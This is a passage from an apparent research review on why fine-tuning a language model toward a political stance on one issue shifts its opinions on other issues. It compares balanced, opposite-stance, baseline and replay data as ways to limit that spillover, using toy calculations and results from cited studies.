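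Instead, the two models changed in similar ways, with no clear tilt to either side. Both rated the Second Amendment and abortion higher than the original model did. On a scale from 0 to 9, the original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 and for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 5. The fine-tuned models sometimes gave 1 for gay marriage and often gave 0 for ICE. The two datasets name different teams but have the same format, so the format is a more likely cause than regional identity.

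Terry offers two possible reasons why other opinions move. One is that the original model tends to deny having beliefs, while every training answer states a preference. The other is that training damaged the model and the new ratings are mostly noise. The study doesn't test either, but some of its details fit noise better. When Terry asked the models to explain their unusual ratings, some answers contradicted the number, and one gave 9 as the correct rating. The original model also gave confident ratings when asked for only a number, so the fine-tuned models didn't have to learn to give one. Learning to state a preference could explain a shift from 5 to 0 on ICE, but not one from 9 to 1 on gay marriage, where the original rating was already far from neutral.

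The training design may have caused some of the noise. Each dataset repeats one question with about a hundred different answers, so the training loss is lowest when the model spreads its probability across many team names. This spread might carry over to other short answers. The original model put at least 95% of its probability on a single digit for eight of the nine questions, while the fine-tuned models spread theirs over more digits. Training on one team name, repeated a hundred times, would show whether the effect depends on varied answers.

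In the larger political experiments, a readiness to state opinions can explain only part of the spillover, because left- and right-leaning training produced opposite results even in tests that gave no credit for staying neutral. IdeoINST's published template tells the model to take a side, and Zhang and colleagues used a similar template with a judge that could only label answers left or right. In Graham and colleagues' forced-choice test, the model picked the left-coded option 60% of the time after balanced economics training, compared with 23% and 84% for the two partisan versions. Readiness matters more in open conversation, where a model can decline to give an opinion.

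If other opinions move because the model has become readier to take sides, adding examples of it declining or giving both sides should limit the spillover. These could be balanced answers, or baseline answers from a model that used to decline. Opposite-stance answers would make the problem worse, because each is another example of taking a side. Coding and how-to answers don't show the model how to handle a political question, so they should make little difference.

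### Where the predictions conflict

The table shows the effect each explanation predicts each kind of added data will have on spillover. All the political answers in the table concern issues other than the target.

| Added data | Shared component | Inferred persona | Forgotten restraint | Readiness to state opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite-stance answers | Smaller, may reverse | Smaller, unless they suggest another character | Little change or larger | Larger |
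| Balanced answers | Smaller if the model began near balance | Smaller | Smaller if close to the model's earlier answers | Smaller |
| Baseline answers | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller if the model used to decline |
| General instruction data | Little change | Somewhat smaller | Smaller | Little change |

Nearly every explanation predicts that baseline answers help, so they are a sensible choice for a developer who doesn't know the cause. For the same reason, researchers would learn little from them about which explanation is right, and would learn more from testing opposite-stance answers and general instruction data. If opposite-stance answers on immigration and taxation also stopped opinions on race and science from shifting, that would favour the shared-component or persona explanation. If coding answers stopped those shifts without weakening the target stance, that would favour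 the forgetting or persona explanation.

Training on a libertarian mixture of stances could help distinguish a persona from a shared left-right component as the reason other opinions move. The researcher would train a model to oppose gun control and support open immigration, then ask it about drug laws and welfare spending. If a single left-right component is responsible, the two trained stances should largely cancel and leave both untrained issues near where they started. If the model adopts a libertarian persona, it should move left on drugs and right on welfare. The signed average of the two shifts could be near zero in either case, so the researcher would have to report each issue separately.

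Varying the voice of the general instruction data could help show whether other opinions move because of forgetting or because the model learns a persona. One mixture would use coding and how-to answers in a chat assistant's tone, and another would rewrite them in the same academic prose as the stance answers. If forgetting is the cause, the assistant's tone should limit spillover more, because it's closer to the earlier training. If the model is learning a persona, the academic prose would probably work better, because it would tie the coding and stance answers to a single writer. Two distinct voices might let the model learn a partisan and an assistant side by side. The persona prediction is less certain, since assistant answers might also pull the whole persona back towards an assistant.

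If a mixture makes the model take sides less often in open answers but leaves its forced choices as partisan as before, it has reduced only the model's readiness to state opinions. Each mixture should also be run with a left-leaning stance and, separately, with a right-leaning one. The forgetting and readiness explanations predict that other opinions will drift the same way in both runs, while the shared-component and persona explanations predict that they will move in opposite directions.

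## Opposite-stance and balanced answers on other issues

No published experiment seems to have trained a model to take one side on one issue and the opposite side on others, then measured its opinions on everything else. Studies that cover several issues usually train a whole ideology at once, as *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) does with tasks such as completing party manifestos. No one seems to have mixed balanced political answers into stance data either. The closest political evidence comes from models that Graham and colleagues trained on balanced answers alone, and the rest of the case for adding political data rests on reasoning.

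A developer who wants a model to oppose gun control could add training answers that support gun control, or answers about taxes that lean left, favour neither side or repeat the model's earlier views. Only the answers supporting gun control directly contradict the trained stance.

### Opposite answers on the target issue

The training loss is lowest when the model gives each kind of answer as often as it occurs in the data. If a quarter of the gun answers support gun control, a well-fitted model will support it about a quarter of the time. Let $d$ be the target shift from the stance answers alone, and suppose the opposite answers would move the model equally far the other way. When they make up a share $p$ of the gun answers, the average target shift is

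$$(1-p)\,d + p\,(-d) = (1-2p)\,d$$

Suppose $d = -0.40$, where negative numbers mean a shift to the right. If a quarter of the answers take the opposite stance ($p = \tfrac{1}{4}$), the average shift halves to −0.20. If spillover follows the model's average stance on guns, this dilution halves it too. At $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$ the average shift is zero, but every answer still sounds partisan, and the model switches between the two sides.

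Labels in the prompts could remove the contradiction. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which each training prompt carries a label for the editorial perspective of the answer. The hypothesis is that a model trained this way will give more even-handed answers when prompted with a new label, "UNBIASED", than models trained with no labels or shuffled ones. A developer could label the two sides of the gun debate this way, but the model might then hold its stance only when the label is present.

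Opposite answers can even strengthen a stance. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Their method, direct preference optimization, uses the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

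where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ the rejected one, $p_0$ the original model, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. In one right-leaning pair, about how to find credible sources, the preferred answer relies on the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, and the rejected one on the *New York Times* and the BBC. The left-leaning answer is there to push the model away from the left.

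A developer could use such pairs to protect other issues, for example by marking the model's earlier answer on immigration as preferred over a right-leaning one. But at the start of training both fractions in the formula equal 1, so the loss is $\log 2$, above its minimum of zero. Training would therefore push the model away from right-leaning immigration answers before any spillover occurred. These pairs would probably act more like mild opposite-stance data than like baseline answers.

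### Other issues in a toy model

The earlier toy calculation, in which each issue's shift is a shared part $g$ plus a part of its own, extends to any addition on other issues. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. The stance data requires a shift of $d$ on the target issue, and the added answers require a shift of $c_i$ on each of $m$ other issues. If training finds the smallest change that fits, it minimises

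$$g^2 + (d-g)^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{m}(c_i-g)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $g$ to zero gives

$$g = \frac{d + c_1 + \dots + c_m}{m+2}$$

Issues missing from the training set move by $g$, which is $d/2$ with no additions and $d/(m+2)$ with baseline answers ($c_i = 0$). The table uses $d = -0.40$ and ten issues besides the target. Its balanced answers lie 0.10 to the right of the model's starting position, which was on the left.

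| Added answers | Shift on each issue they cover | Shift on each remaining issue | Average size over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Baseline, three issues | 0 | −0.08 | 0.06 |
| Baseline, eight issues | 0 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Opposite, one issue | +0.40 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Opposite, two issues | +0.40 | +0.10 | 0.16 |
| Mildly opposite, four issues | +0.10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Balanced, three issues | −0.10 | −0.14 | 0.13 |

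Opposite-stance answers have the drawback of giving the model a left-leaning opinion on each issue they cover, but the developer can make each opinion weaker by covering more issues. Any set of added shifts that sums to +0.40 brings $g$ to zero, so moving four issues left by 0.10 each works as well as moving one by 0.40.

Adding left-leaning answers on one issue and right-leaning answers on another limits spillover no more than adding baseline answers on both. The two shifts cancel in the sum, so the remaining issues move by −0.10 in either case. The partisan answers also give the model two more partisan opinions.

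Balanced answers do worse than baseline answers here because they shift the model in the same direction as the stance. In this model, they help against a rightward stance only when the distance to the centre is smaller than the spillover would have been without them. If the centre were 0.20 to the right of the original model, they wouldn't reduce spillover to the remaining issues at all, however many issues they covered. With a leftward stance of $d = +0.40$ and the balanced answers from the table, the remaining issues move by only +0.02. The same added data would therefore remove 90% of the spillover from a leftward stance but 30% of the spillover from a rightward one.

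By construction, the target always moves the full distance, so the toy model gives no estimate of what the additions cost the trained stance.

### Where the toy model is too simple

An even split between the shared part and the target's own part underestimates the spillover in the GPT-4.1 economics experiment, which was 75% to 88% of the target shift. Multiplying $g^2$ by a weight $\lambda$ in the sum above corrects for this and changes the denominator to $m+1+\lambda$. An even split corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, while the observed spillover corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.33 (for 75%) or 0.14 (for 88%). With these lower weights, baseline answers on three issues would leave about 30% of the spillover instead of 40%. Opposite answers on one issue still bring $g$ to zero for any $\lambda$.

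A bigger problem is the assumption that positions on different issues share a single component. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites research showing that political ideology in the United States has an economic and a social dimension. Language models' positions don't always fit on a single dimension either. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' positions with those of voters and members of Congress. On a single dimension, most models look moderate next to US legislators. Adding a second dimension shows that they are more liberal on civil rights and social justice than most Democrats in Congress. Mistral Large gives liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing.

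Suppose there are two shared parts, one economic and one social, and the target issue is immigration, which involves both wages and culture. Immigration's shift is the sum of both shared parts and a part of its own, while every other issue depends on only one shared part. With $d = -0.40$ again, the smallest changes are as follows.

| Added answers on one economic issue | Shift on other economic issues | Shift on social issues |
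|---|---|---|
| None | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Baseline | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| Opposite | +0.08 | −0.24 |

Holding the model's economic views in place shifts more of the change to its social views. Adding left-leaning economic answers nearly doubles the spillover on social issues and leaves a model that leans left on economics and right on culture. With baseline answers, a developer who tested only economic questions would see an improvement and miss the damage elsewhere. If opinions cluster in this way, both the added answers and the test questions need to cover every cluster.

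The political experiments don't settle how many shared parts there are. Training GPT-4.1 on economics moved its answers on all ten topics in the same direction, and most of the political neurons that Zhang and colleagues found were common to all six of their topics. Both results favour one dominant part. But the model that Graham and colleagues trained on a classical-music snob's answers moved right on personal relationships and left on the environment, which a single part can't explain.

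In the toy model, opinions can also move equally far in either direction, but Llama-2-7B's gender score started too close to the left end of the scale to move much further left. On such an issue, adding left-leaning answers to offset a right-leaning target stance would be close to adding baseline answers, while adding right-leaning answers to offset a left-leaning one could move the model's opinion a long way. Such starting points may be common, since *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* puts about half of the positions it measured to the left of the average strong Democrat and about 3% to the right of the average strong Republican.

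### Balanced economics answers on their own

Graham and colleagues did not mix their balanced economics answers with the partisan ones, so their experiment can't show whether balanced answers would keep a model's other opinions from changing while it learns a stance.

Balanced training moved GPT-4.1's economics score from 0.54 to 0.50, the midpoint of the scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The other ten topics shifted slightly to the right, by 0.05 on average, but unevenly, with changes of −0.11 on criminal justice, −0.10 on the environment and −0.02 on cultural taste. Training on a balanced set of practical answers about business and finance moved these ten topics by less than 0.01 on average, but that set has only 62 questions, so the model received far fewer updates.

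In Gemma-3 12B, the balanced answers moved other opinions further right (−0.060) than the right-leaning ones did (−0.039), and the individual topics suggest why.

| Topic | Score before training | Shift after balanced answers | Shift after right-leaning answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | 0.65 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| History before 1900 | 0.63 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Environment | 0.61 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
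| Education | 0.58 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| Non-Western politics | 0.57 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Chinese politics | 0.54 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

After balanced training, each of the eleven political topics moved between 63% and 91% of the way to the midpoint of 0.50, by the rounded scores. Training on right-leaning answers produced no such pattern. Gemma seems to have learned from the economics training to write balanced answers on other subjects, and because it started on the left, this registered as a move to the right. Noise may explain some of the movement, since topics that scored high by chance before training would tend to score lower afterwards.

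On forced-choice questions, however, Gemma moved further from an even split. It picked the left-coded option 38.6% of the time before training and 32.1% after training on the balanced answers. An even split isn't necessarily neutral, because the split depends on how the options are worded. Still, the two tests together suggest that balanced training made Gemma's prose more even-handed while its choices shifted right.

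Results on OpinionQA's survey questions partly support Graham and colleagues' suggestion that balanced economics carries right-coded implications. Balanced training increased the similarity of GPT-4.1's answers to those of Republicans (from 0.662 to 0.690) more than to those of Democrats (from 0.709 to 0.724). The same content in a chat assistant's tone also brought the model closer to both parties, but the difference between its similarity to Democrats and to Republicans barely changed (0.046, compared with 0.047 before training). The academic prose may therefore account for some of the right-coded implications.

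Training on GPT-4.1's own economics answers would have been a useful comparison, because baseline answers start from a different place. If the model's answers $y$ to a prompt are sampled at its own probabilities, the average gradient of their log-probability is

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x) = 0$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. On average, then, baseline answers don't push the model anywhere at the start of training, and they push back only once it has begun to drift. Answers by another writer, however balanced, push from the first update. The result holds only on average, and a few hundred fixed samples repeated for several epochs would still cause some drift.

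### An early depolarising model

Training a model towards the political middle predates this control. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 24 chat models eleven political orientation tests and found that most models scored left of centre on nearly all of them. He then fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5. He trained LeftWingGPT on text from left-leaning magazines and authors, RightWingGPT on text from right-leaning ones, and DepolarizingGPT on the writings of a think tank, the Institute for Cultural Evolution, and Steve McIntosh's book *Developmental Politics*. He also trained all three on synthetic answers to political questions, and DepolarizingGPT's answers were meant to integrate left- and right-leaning perspectives. DepolarizingGPT's training set had 14,293 pieces of text and 17.1 million tokens.

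LeftWingGPT moved left, RightWingGPT moved right, and DepolarizingGPT ended up closer to the centre on average. Text written to bring the two sides together can therefore move a model's general political position. Rozado had no target issue, so the experiment did not test whether such text would stop a stance trained on one issue from changing the model's opinions on others.

Rozado's discussion of central scores is more useful for mixing. A model can score near the centre by giving moderate answers throughout (his interpretation of DepolarizingGPT), by giving strong answers on both sides that cancel out, or by answering almost at random. The base models he tested, which had no training as assistants, scored close to the centre, and their answers were mostly indistinguishable from random ones. Mixed-in data that damaged a model would therefore look like successful balancing on these tests.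 Reporting the spread of a model's answers and the share that are incoherent would help to tell these cases apart.

### Neutral compared with what?

If a model starts out left-leaning, "neutral" could mean either keeping its existing opinions or moving them to the centre. Spillover includes any movement from the model's earlier position, so balanced data that corrects an existing lean increases spillover. A developer who wants that correction should measure distance from the centre separately. Otherwise, they could mistake a rightward drift caused by the stance data for the intended correction.

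A model's position before political fine-tuning is not necessarily neutral. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) finds that instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, moved models significantly to the left in all three open-weight families tested. Baseline answers preserve any such lean, but a developer can collect them without deciding where the political centre is.

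Someone has to decide what counts as a balanced answer. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that no way of deciding is fully neutral, partly because avoiding a position can itself help one side, and recommends approximations instead. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) lists eight, including refusing to answer, presenting a range of reasonable views and being open about a bias. Training on refusals would make the model take sides less often but leave largely untested which side it picks when forced to choose, whereas training on answers that present several views would teach it to discuss every issue at length.

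*Embracing Contradiction* also refers to the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Rawls considered neutrality of effect impossible, because institutions such as schools inevitably favour some ways of life. The balanced economics answers are a small example of the difference between aim and effect. The team meant them to favour neither side, but fine-tuning on them still moved GPT-4.1 to the right on every other topic.

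Equal space for every opinion may not be the right goal either. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a strong correlation between the political content of training data and the behaviour of the resulting models, but declines to recommend equal balance as a correction because giving all opinions an equal chance could even violate constitutions or human rights. Anyone writing balanced answers about immigration has to decide which views to include, and that choice affects where the middle falls.

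*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* measures neutrality through even-handedness, using Anthropic's Paired Prompts method. The method sets the same task for each political side, such as writing a persuasive essay, and compares how well the model serves both. The experiment has 3,240 new pairs of prompts in 60 categories. For a developer who adds balanced answers, this would be a useful extra test on the issues outside the target. It couldn't replace a measure of the model's opinions, because a model could write equally good essays for both sides and still lean left when asked for its own view.

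Balanced output may also leave political leanings intact inside the model. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned model gave neutral answers covering several perspectives to all 84 open-ended prompts, although its internal partisan scores remained slightly right of centre. The paper suggests that the left lean found in earlier studies may come from test formats that force a choice. If so, adding balanced answers might teach a model to hedge in open conversation without stopping the shift in its internal leanings.

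### Breaking the link between issues

Classifiers can have a related problem with misleading correlations. A model trained to recognise negative film reviews might learn that the word "horror" signals a negative review, if most of the horror films in its data got negative reviews. Graham and colleagues cite work by Sagawa and colleagues on such correlations, which hold for most examples but fail for a minority. One remedy is group balancing, which adds or reweights examples until horror films have as many positive reviews as negative ones. Another is counterfactual augmentation, which takes a negative review of a horror film, edits only the words that express the verdict, and adds the new version as a positive review.

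In political fine-tuning, a model may wrongly link one opinion to the rest of a party's positions. Full group balancing would need every combination of views on guns and taxes, including support for gun control. A developer who wants a firm stance against gun control can use only the half that opposes it, by adding equal numbers of left- and right-leaning answers on taxes. In the toy model, these tax answers average out to no shift on taxes and protect the remaining issues as well as baseline answers on taxes would. If spillover comes from an inferred persona, the mixture might protect those issues better than baseline answers, because the implied writer has no consistent party. But the model would also learn to write partisan answers about taxes.

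Counterfactual augmentation suggests writing added answers that differ from the original ones only in issue and stance. For example, one question could ask whether people should need a licence to buy a gun, and another whether they should need one to cut hair. The gun answer would oppose the licence and the hairdressing answer would support it, but both would have the same length, tone and structure, so only the issue would determine the side. If the gun answers were academic and the added answers were chatty, the model could learn to choose a side by tone.

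The analogy has limits. Researchers can tell which correlations are misleading in film reviews because each review has a correct label, but no such label exists for whether an opponent of gun control should also want lower taxes. Methods that improve a classifier's accuracy on unusual examples may not stop a text generator from drifting on subjects outside its training set.

IdeoINST would suit a direct test because it pairs left- and right-leaning answers. But Chen and colleagues did not release those answers, to prevent misuse, so other researchers would need to generate new ones. They could train one model on right-leaning gun answers alone, a second on the same gun answers plus left-leaning economic answers, and a third on the gun answers plus baseline economic answers. They could then measure each model's opinions on gender and race. If all issues share one political component, adding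 the left-leaning economic answers should keep these opinions roughly unchanged. If the economic and social components are separate and guns draw on both, adding those answers should move opinions on gender and race further right than the gun answers do alone.

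## General instruction data and replay

Developers who add general instruction data do not have to decide what a balanced political answer should say. It is also the main kind of added data that political experiments have tested. Outside politics, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), which studies when in training to introduce specialised data, calls replay the most widely adopted defence against forgetting.

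### How replay works

Before fine-tuning, the developer collects a pool of examples of behaviour that the model should keep. They can come from storage, such as the model's original training data, or the model can generate them. At each step, the training program draws some stance examples and some pool examples, then changes the weights to lower a weighted sum of their losses:

$$L = L_{\text{stance}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

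*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss of this form. A larger $\lambda$ gives the pool more weight. Shuffling general examples into the training file has the same effect without an explicit $\lambda$. If the file has equal numbers of stance and general examples, all weighted equally, $\lambda$ is effectively 1.

The replay loss can be the ordinary next-token loss, which trains the model to imitate the text in the pool. Alternatively, it can compare the model's probabilities with those of the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

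$$\sum_{v} p_0(v \mid h)\,\log\frac{p_0(v \mid h)}{p_\theta(v \mid h)}$$

Here $h$ is the text so far, $v$ runs over every possible next token, and $p_0$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities from the original model and the model in training. The sum is zero when the two models give every token the same probability.

Suppose the original model gives one word a 70% chance of coming next and another word 30%. The KL loss doesn't change these probabilities as long as the model in training still matches them. The next-token loss raises the probability of whichever word appears in the pool, and these changes cancel out only over many samples. The KL loss therefore avoids the random drift that a few hundred fixed baseline answers would cause. But it needs the original model's probabilities at every token, so a developer can't use it with a fine-tuning service that accepts only a file of example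 answers.

### From addition problems to chat models

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered them all correctly. After a single round of training on 17 problems involving the number two, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. In another experiment, a network easily learned two lists of paired items when it was trained on both at once.

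Replay restores some of that joint training. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) traces the idea to Robins, who in 1995 proposed "rehearsal", or showing the network earlier material again as it learns. Later versions either stored some past examples or used a generative model to produce new ones.

A language model can generate its own replay data. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024), the model reads a few sample instructions with answers and writes more like them. The method then refines the answers and mixes a selection of these examples into the next round of training. This approach suits developers who work with a published model but don't have its training data.

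Marek and colleagues use no sample instructions and let the model write freely. They trained a two-million-parameter model on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition, one after another. Without replay, it forgot the earlier tasks. When the model generated examples before each new task and these were replayed during training, the forgetting disappeared. In a 205-million-parameter model trained on general web text and then on mathematics, replaying self-generated text worked as well as replaying the real training data.

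They also found that a model with six million parameters, trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, had so little spare capacity that it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with replay. A single political stance probably needs far less capacity than a language, so this limit may matter little here, but nobody seems to have checked.

### Whose answers to replay

A developer can download a public instruction set for general data, but people or other models wrote its answers. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) tested whether this matters. They taught three chat models of about three to four billion parameters new facts from biomedical articles or technical documents. Each update combined 32 factual answers with 32 replayed ones. The table shows the average fall on five tests of general ability, in percentage points.

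| Replayed text | Replay loss | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.1 |
| Text the model wrote without a prompt | KL | 9.2 |
| The instruction set's own answers | Next-token | 7.5 |
| The model's answers to the same instructions | Next-token | 3.1 |
| The model's answers to the same instructions | KL | 2.4 |

Using the set's answers instead of the model's own more than doubled the forgetting, with the same instructions and the same loss. Another writer's answers give the model new habits to learn. Marek and colleagues saw a worse case when they taught a one-billion-parameter Llama chat model to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware. They used text from the training set of a different model, OLMo 3, as replay data. This replay caused more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning when they used the next-token loss, but almost eliminated forgetting when they used the KL loss.

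The last row of the table is a clear example of selective mixing outside politics. Models trained this way learned as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning (102%) but forgot only 9% as much. In the same experiment, models trained with low-rank adapters learned 34% as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot 49% as much.

Unprompted text nearly eliminated forgetting in the Llama experiment, but Shi and colleagues found that it left about a third of the forgetting. The choice of tests may explain some of this difference. The Llama experiment used three multiple-choice tests of knowledge, while Shi and colleagues mostly used tests that require a written answer. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores on those written tests by 35 points on average but barely changed scores on their one multiple-choice test. Since people usually encounter a chat model's political opinions in written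 answers, a replay pool for political fine-tuning should probably consist of chat answers too.

### Whether coding answers can protect political opinions

The main objection to general data is that replay protects only what the pool covers. The replay loss measures changes on the pool's prompts and, as Shi and colleagues point out, affects the model's answers to other prompts only through shared weights. A pool of coding and how-to answers therefore doesn't directly protect the model's opinions on immigration from change.

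Some experiments outside politics support the objection. *RECALL* (2026) describes a robot-control model that was trained further on examples of recovering from failures in certain tasks. The model's performance on other tasks held up when the replay data was the full original dataset or one broad part of it, but declined when the replay covered only the tasks being corrected. *CapTrack* (2026) compares fine-tuning on legal material with and without general replay data. Whether replay reduced forgetting depended on the model, the ability and the training method, and some abilities declined more with replay than without it.

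The success of Shi and colleagues doesn't resolve the objection, because they didn't test any kind of behaviour far from their data pool. The pool covered instruction following, academic tasks, mathematics, code and translation, and the tests covered nearly the same areas.

A possible reply is that a chat model's political answers depend partly on the assistant persona, which all its answers share. Coding answers might keep that persona stable even though they never mention politics. Developers already use replay with a similar aim. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), on a model built from Nemotron 3 Super, describes mixing some of Nemotron's original training data with conversations Nemotron generated. This was meant to "anchor" the ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

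The kind of damage caused by fine-tuning on facts gives some support to the persona reply. The new factual answers averaged about 30 tokens, and after training on them the models answered nearly everything briefly. On one set of general instructions, the median response fell from 190 words to 20. When asked to write a friend a letter in lower case urging them to vote, one model produced a single eight-word sentence. The models had learned a style of answering that spread to unrelated requests, and replaying ordinary assistant answers largely prevented this. A political persona may spread in the same way, although political opinions are a different kind of trait from answer length.

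*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) suggests how narrow data has this effect. If all the training examples share a subject, a model can lower its loss by developing a constant bias towards that subject. The team compared models' activations before and after narrow fine-tuning on the first few tokens of unrelated web text, and the differences often revealed the subject of the training. When they removed the constant bias, the models did worse on their training data, and two of the three did better on ordinary text.

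The team then trained three small models on 40,000 documents containing false facts, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary web text. Even one web text for every ten documents reduced the traces substantially. In Llama 3.2 1B, this ratio removed them almost entirely, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

Fine-tuning a model on two hundred essays in defence of free markets might teach it to favour the political right all the time, because nothing in the data penalises it for doing so. General examples penalise this habit wherever it makes their ordinary answers less likely. However, the model could avoid the penalty by dropping the habit only on non-political questions.

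### The 1:1 test

Graham and colleagues ran the most direct political test, following a suggestion from Minder and colleagues. They mixed each set of 200 partisan economics answers with 200 general answers about programming, productivity and everyday tasks, without overt political content. They kept the settings of the unmixed runs, and the mixed file was twice as long, so GPT-4.1 was still trained on every economics answer four times. Any fall in spillover therefore did not come from less training on the stance.

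The table compares the shifts on the ten topics outside economics. Negative numbers are shifts to the right, on a scale of length 1. The means were calculated from the rows.

| Topic | Right-leaning, unmixed | Right-leaning, mixed | Left-leaning, unmixed | Left-leaning, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | 0.00 | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | −0.05 | +0.20 | +0.11 |
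| Environment | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 | +0.14 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.11 |
| Moral foundations | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.06 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | −0.02 | +0.23 | +0.10 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.01 | +0.23 | +0.10 |
| Education | −0.21 | −0.03 | +0.19 | +0.11 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.01 | +0.15 | +0.07 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.01 | +0.20 | +0.04 |
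| Mean | −0.20 | −0.02 | +0.19 | +0.10 |

The left-leaning model kept about half of its spillover, and the shift remained statistically significant on all ten topics. The right-leaning model kept 12% (14% if shifts in both directions count), and its shift remained significant on only two topics, the environment and science. That count could easily change, because the interval for science ends at zero after rounding, and those for non-Western politics and education barely include zero.

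Answers with no political content reduced political spillover, by a lot in one direction, which is evidence against the strongest form of the coverage objection. They didn't remove it, and neither did the much larger share of general data in Chen and colleagues' experiment on gender answers.

### Why the right-leaning model lost more

Graham and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's left lean before fine-tuning. Right-leaning answers have to counteract that lean, so they lose more of their effect when general data dilutes them.

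The unmixed runs don't show such resistance, since the two stances moved the other topics almost equally far. The explanation therefore holds only if the original lean matters more when the training is weaker. Two other results from the same study fit that pattern. Right-leaning examples in a prompt caused far less spillover than left-leaning ones, and rewriting the training answers in a chat assistant's tone reduced spillover more in the right-leaning model than in the left-leaning one.

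The general examples may also have moved the model left by themselves. Suppose that mixing shrinks both spillovers to the same fraction $r$ and adds the same shift $c$. The means in the table then give

$$-0.20\,r + c = -0.02, \qquad 0.19\,r + c = 0.10$$

The solution is $r \approx 0.31$ and $c \approx +0.04$. If this account is right, each model kept about 31% of its spillover, and a small leftward drift made one model appear to keep an eighth and the other a half. Two unknowns will fit almost any two results, so the fit is no evidence for the account. A developer could test it by training GPT-4.1 on the 200 general answers alone, which should move the model left by about 0.04. The study's list of trained models doesn't include that run.

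Kamal and colleagues' results with general assistant conversations make such a drift plausible. The direction of the drift varied between models, so the same general data might protect a left-leaning stance better in another model. Chance could also play a part, since the team trained only one model on each mixture.

### Whether the economics opinion survived

Graham and colleagues report no mixed model's score on the 25 held-out economics questions, so target retention is unknown.

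For the left-leaning model, a target shift near the unmixed +0.26 would mean that the general data confined the stance, while a shift near +0.13 would mean that the data only diluted it. For the right-leaning model, dilution would shrink the target shift from −0.23 to about −0.03. That seems unlikely, because the model saw as many economics answers as before and none of the general answers contradicted them, but this is only an inference.

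In experiments on other subjects, replay has had mixed effects on the fine-tuning target. Replaying general answers did not hurt the fact-learning models' performance on their target, but Llama 3.2 1B learned false facts less well when web text made up a small part of its data. Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that replaying general web text made a small model's target data up to 1.87 times as efficient during fine-tuning. In models with eight billion parameters, replay improved web navigation by 4.5% and accuracy on Basque questions by 2%. All of these targets are facts or skills, which a model may retain differently from opinions.

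If the economics opinions survived the mixing, the 1:1 test would support two of the explanations for spillover, forgotten restraint and an inferred persona. The explanations based on a shared political component and on a readiness to state opinions both predict that coding answers would make little difference. Testing the mixed models on the same 25 economics questions would show whether the opinions survived, and it would need no further training.

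### Extreme answers and tone

Graham and colleagues report the same asymmetry in extreme answers. They scored models on a scale where 1 is safe, and the original model scored 0.86. They report that mixing raised the right-leaning model's score from 0.60 to 0.78, most of the way back to the original, while the left-leaning model's score was essentially unchanged, at 0.89 with mixing and 0.88 without.

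These scores don't support the claim about the left-leaning model, because they all come from the 85 prompts for extreme right-wing content. The unmixed left-leaning model was already slightly safer than the original on those prompts, so there was no added extremity for mixing to remove. On a matching set of prompts for extreme left-wing views, the unmixed left-leaning model gave more extreme answers than the original (0.37 compared with 0.11, where 0 is safe). The team didn't report results for a mixed model on that set, so whether general data reduces left-wing extremity remains an open question.

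The right-wing prompts offer some evidence of asymmetry in a different column, which lists scores for the political lean of each answer. After mixing, the right-leaning model kept about a third of its shift in lean, and the left-leaning model kept about 60%. The column's caption seems to have the ends of the scale reversed, since right-leaning models score closer to the end labelled "left", but this doesn't affect the fractions. The gap between the two models is narrower than on the ten ordinary topics. The right-leaning model also kept about 30% of its added extremity, more than twice the fraction it kept of its average spillover. A developer who checked only ordinary questions could overestimate how much the general data had helped.

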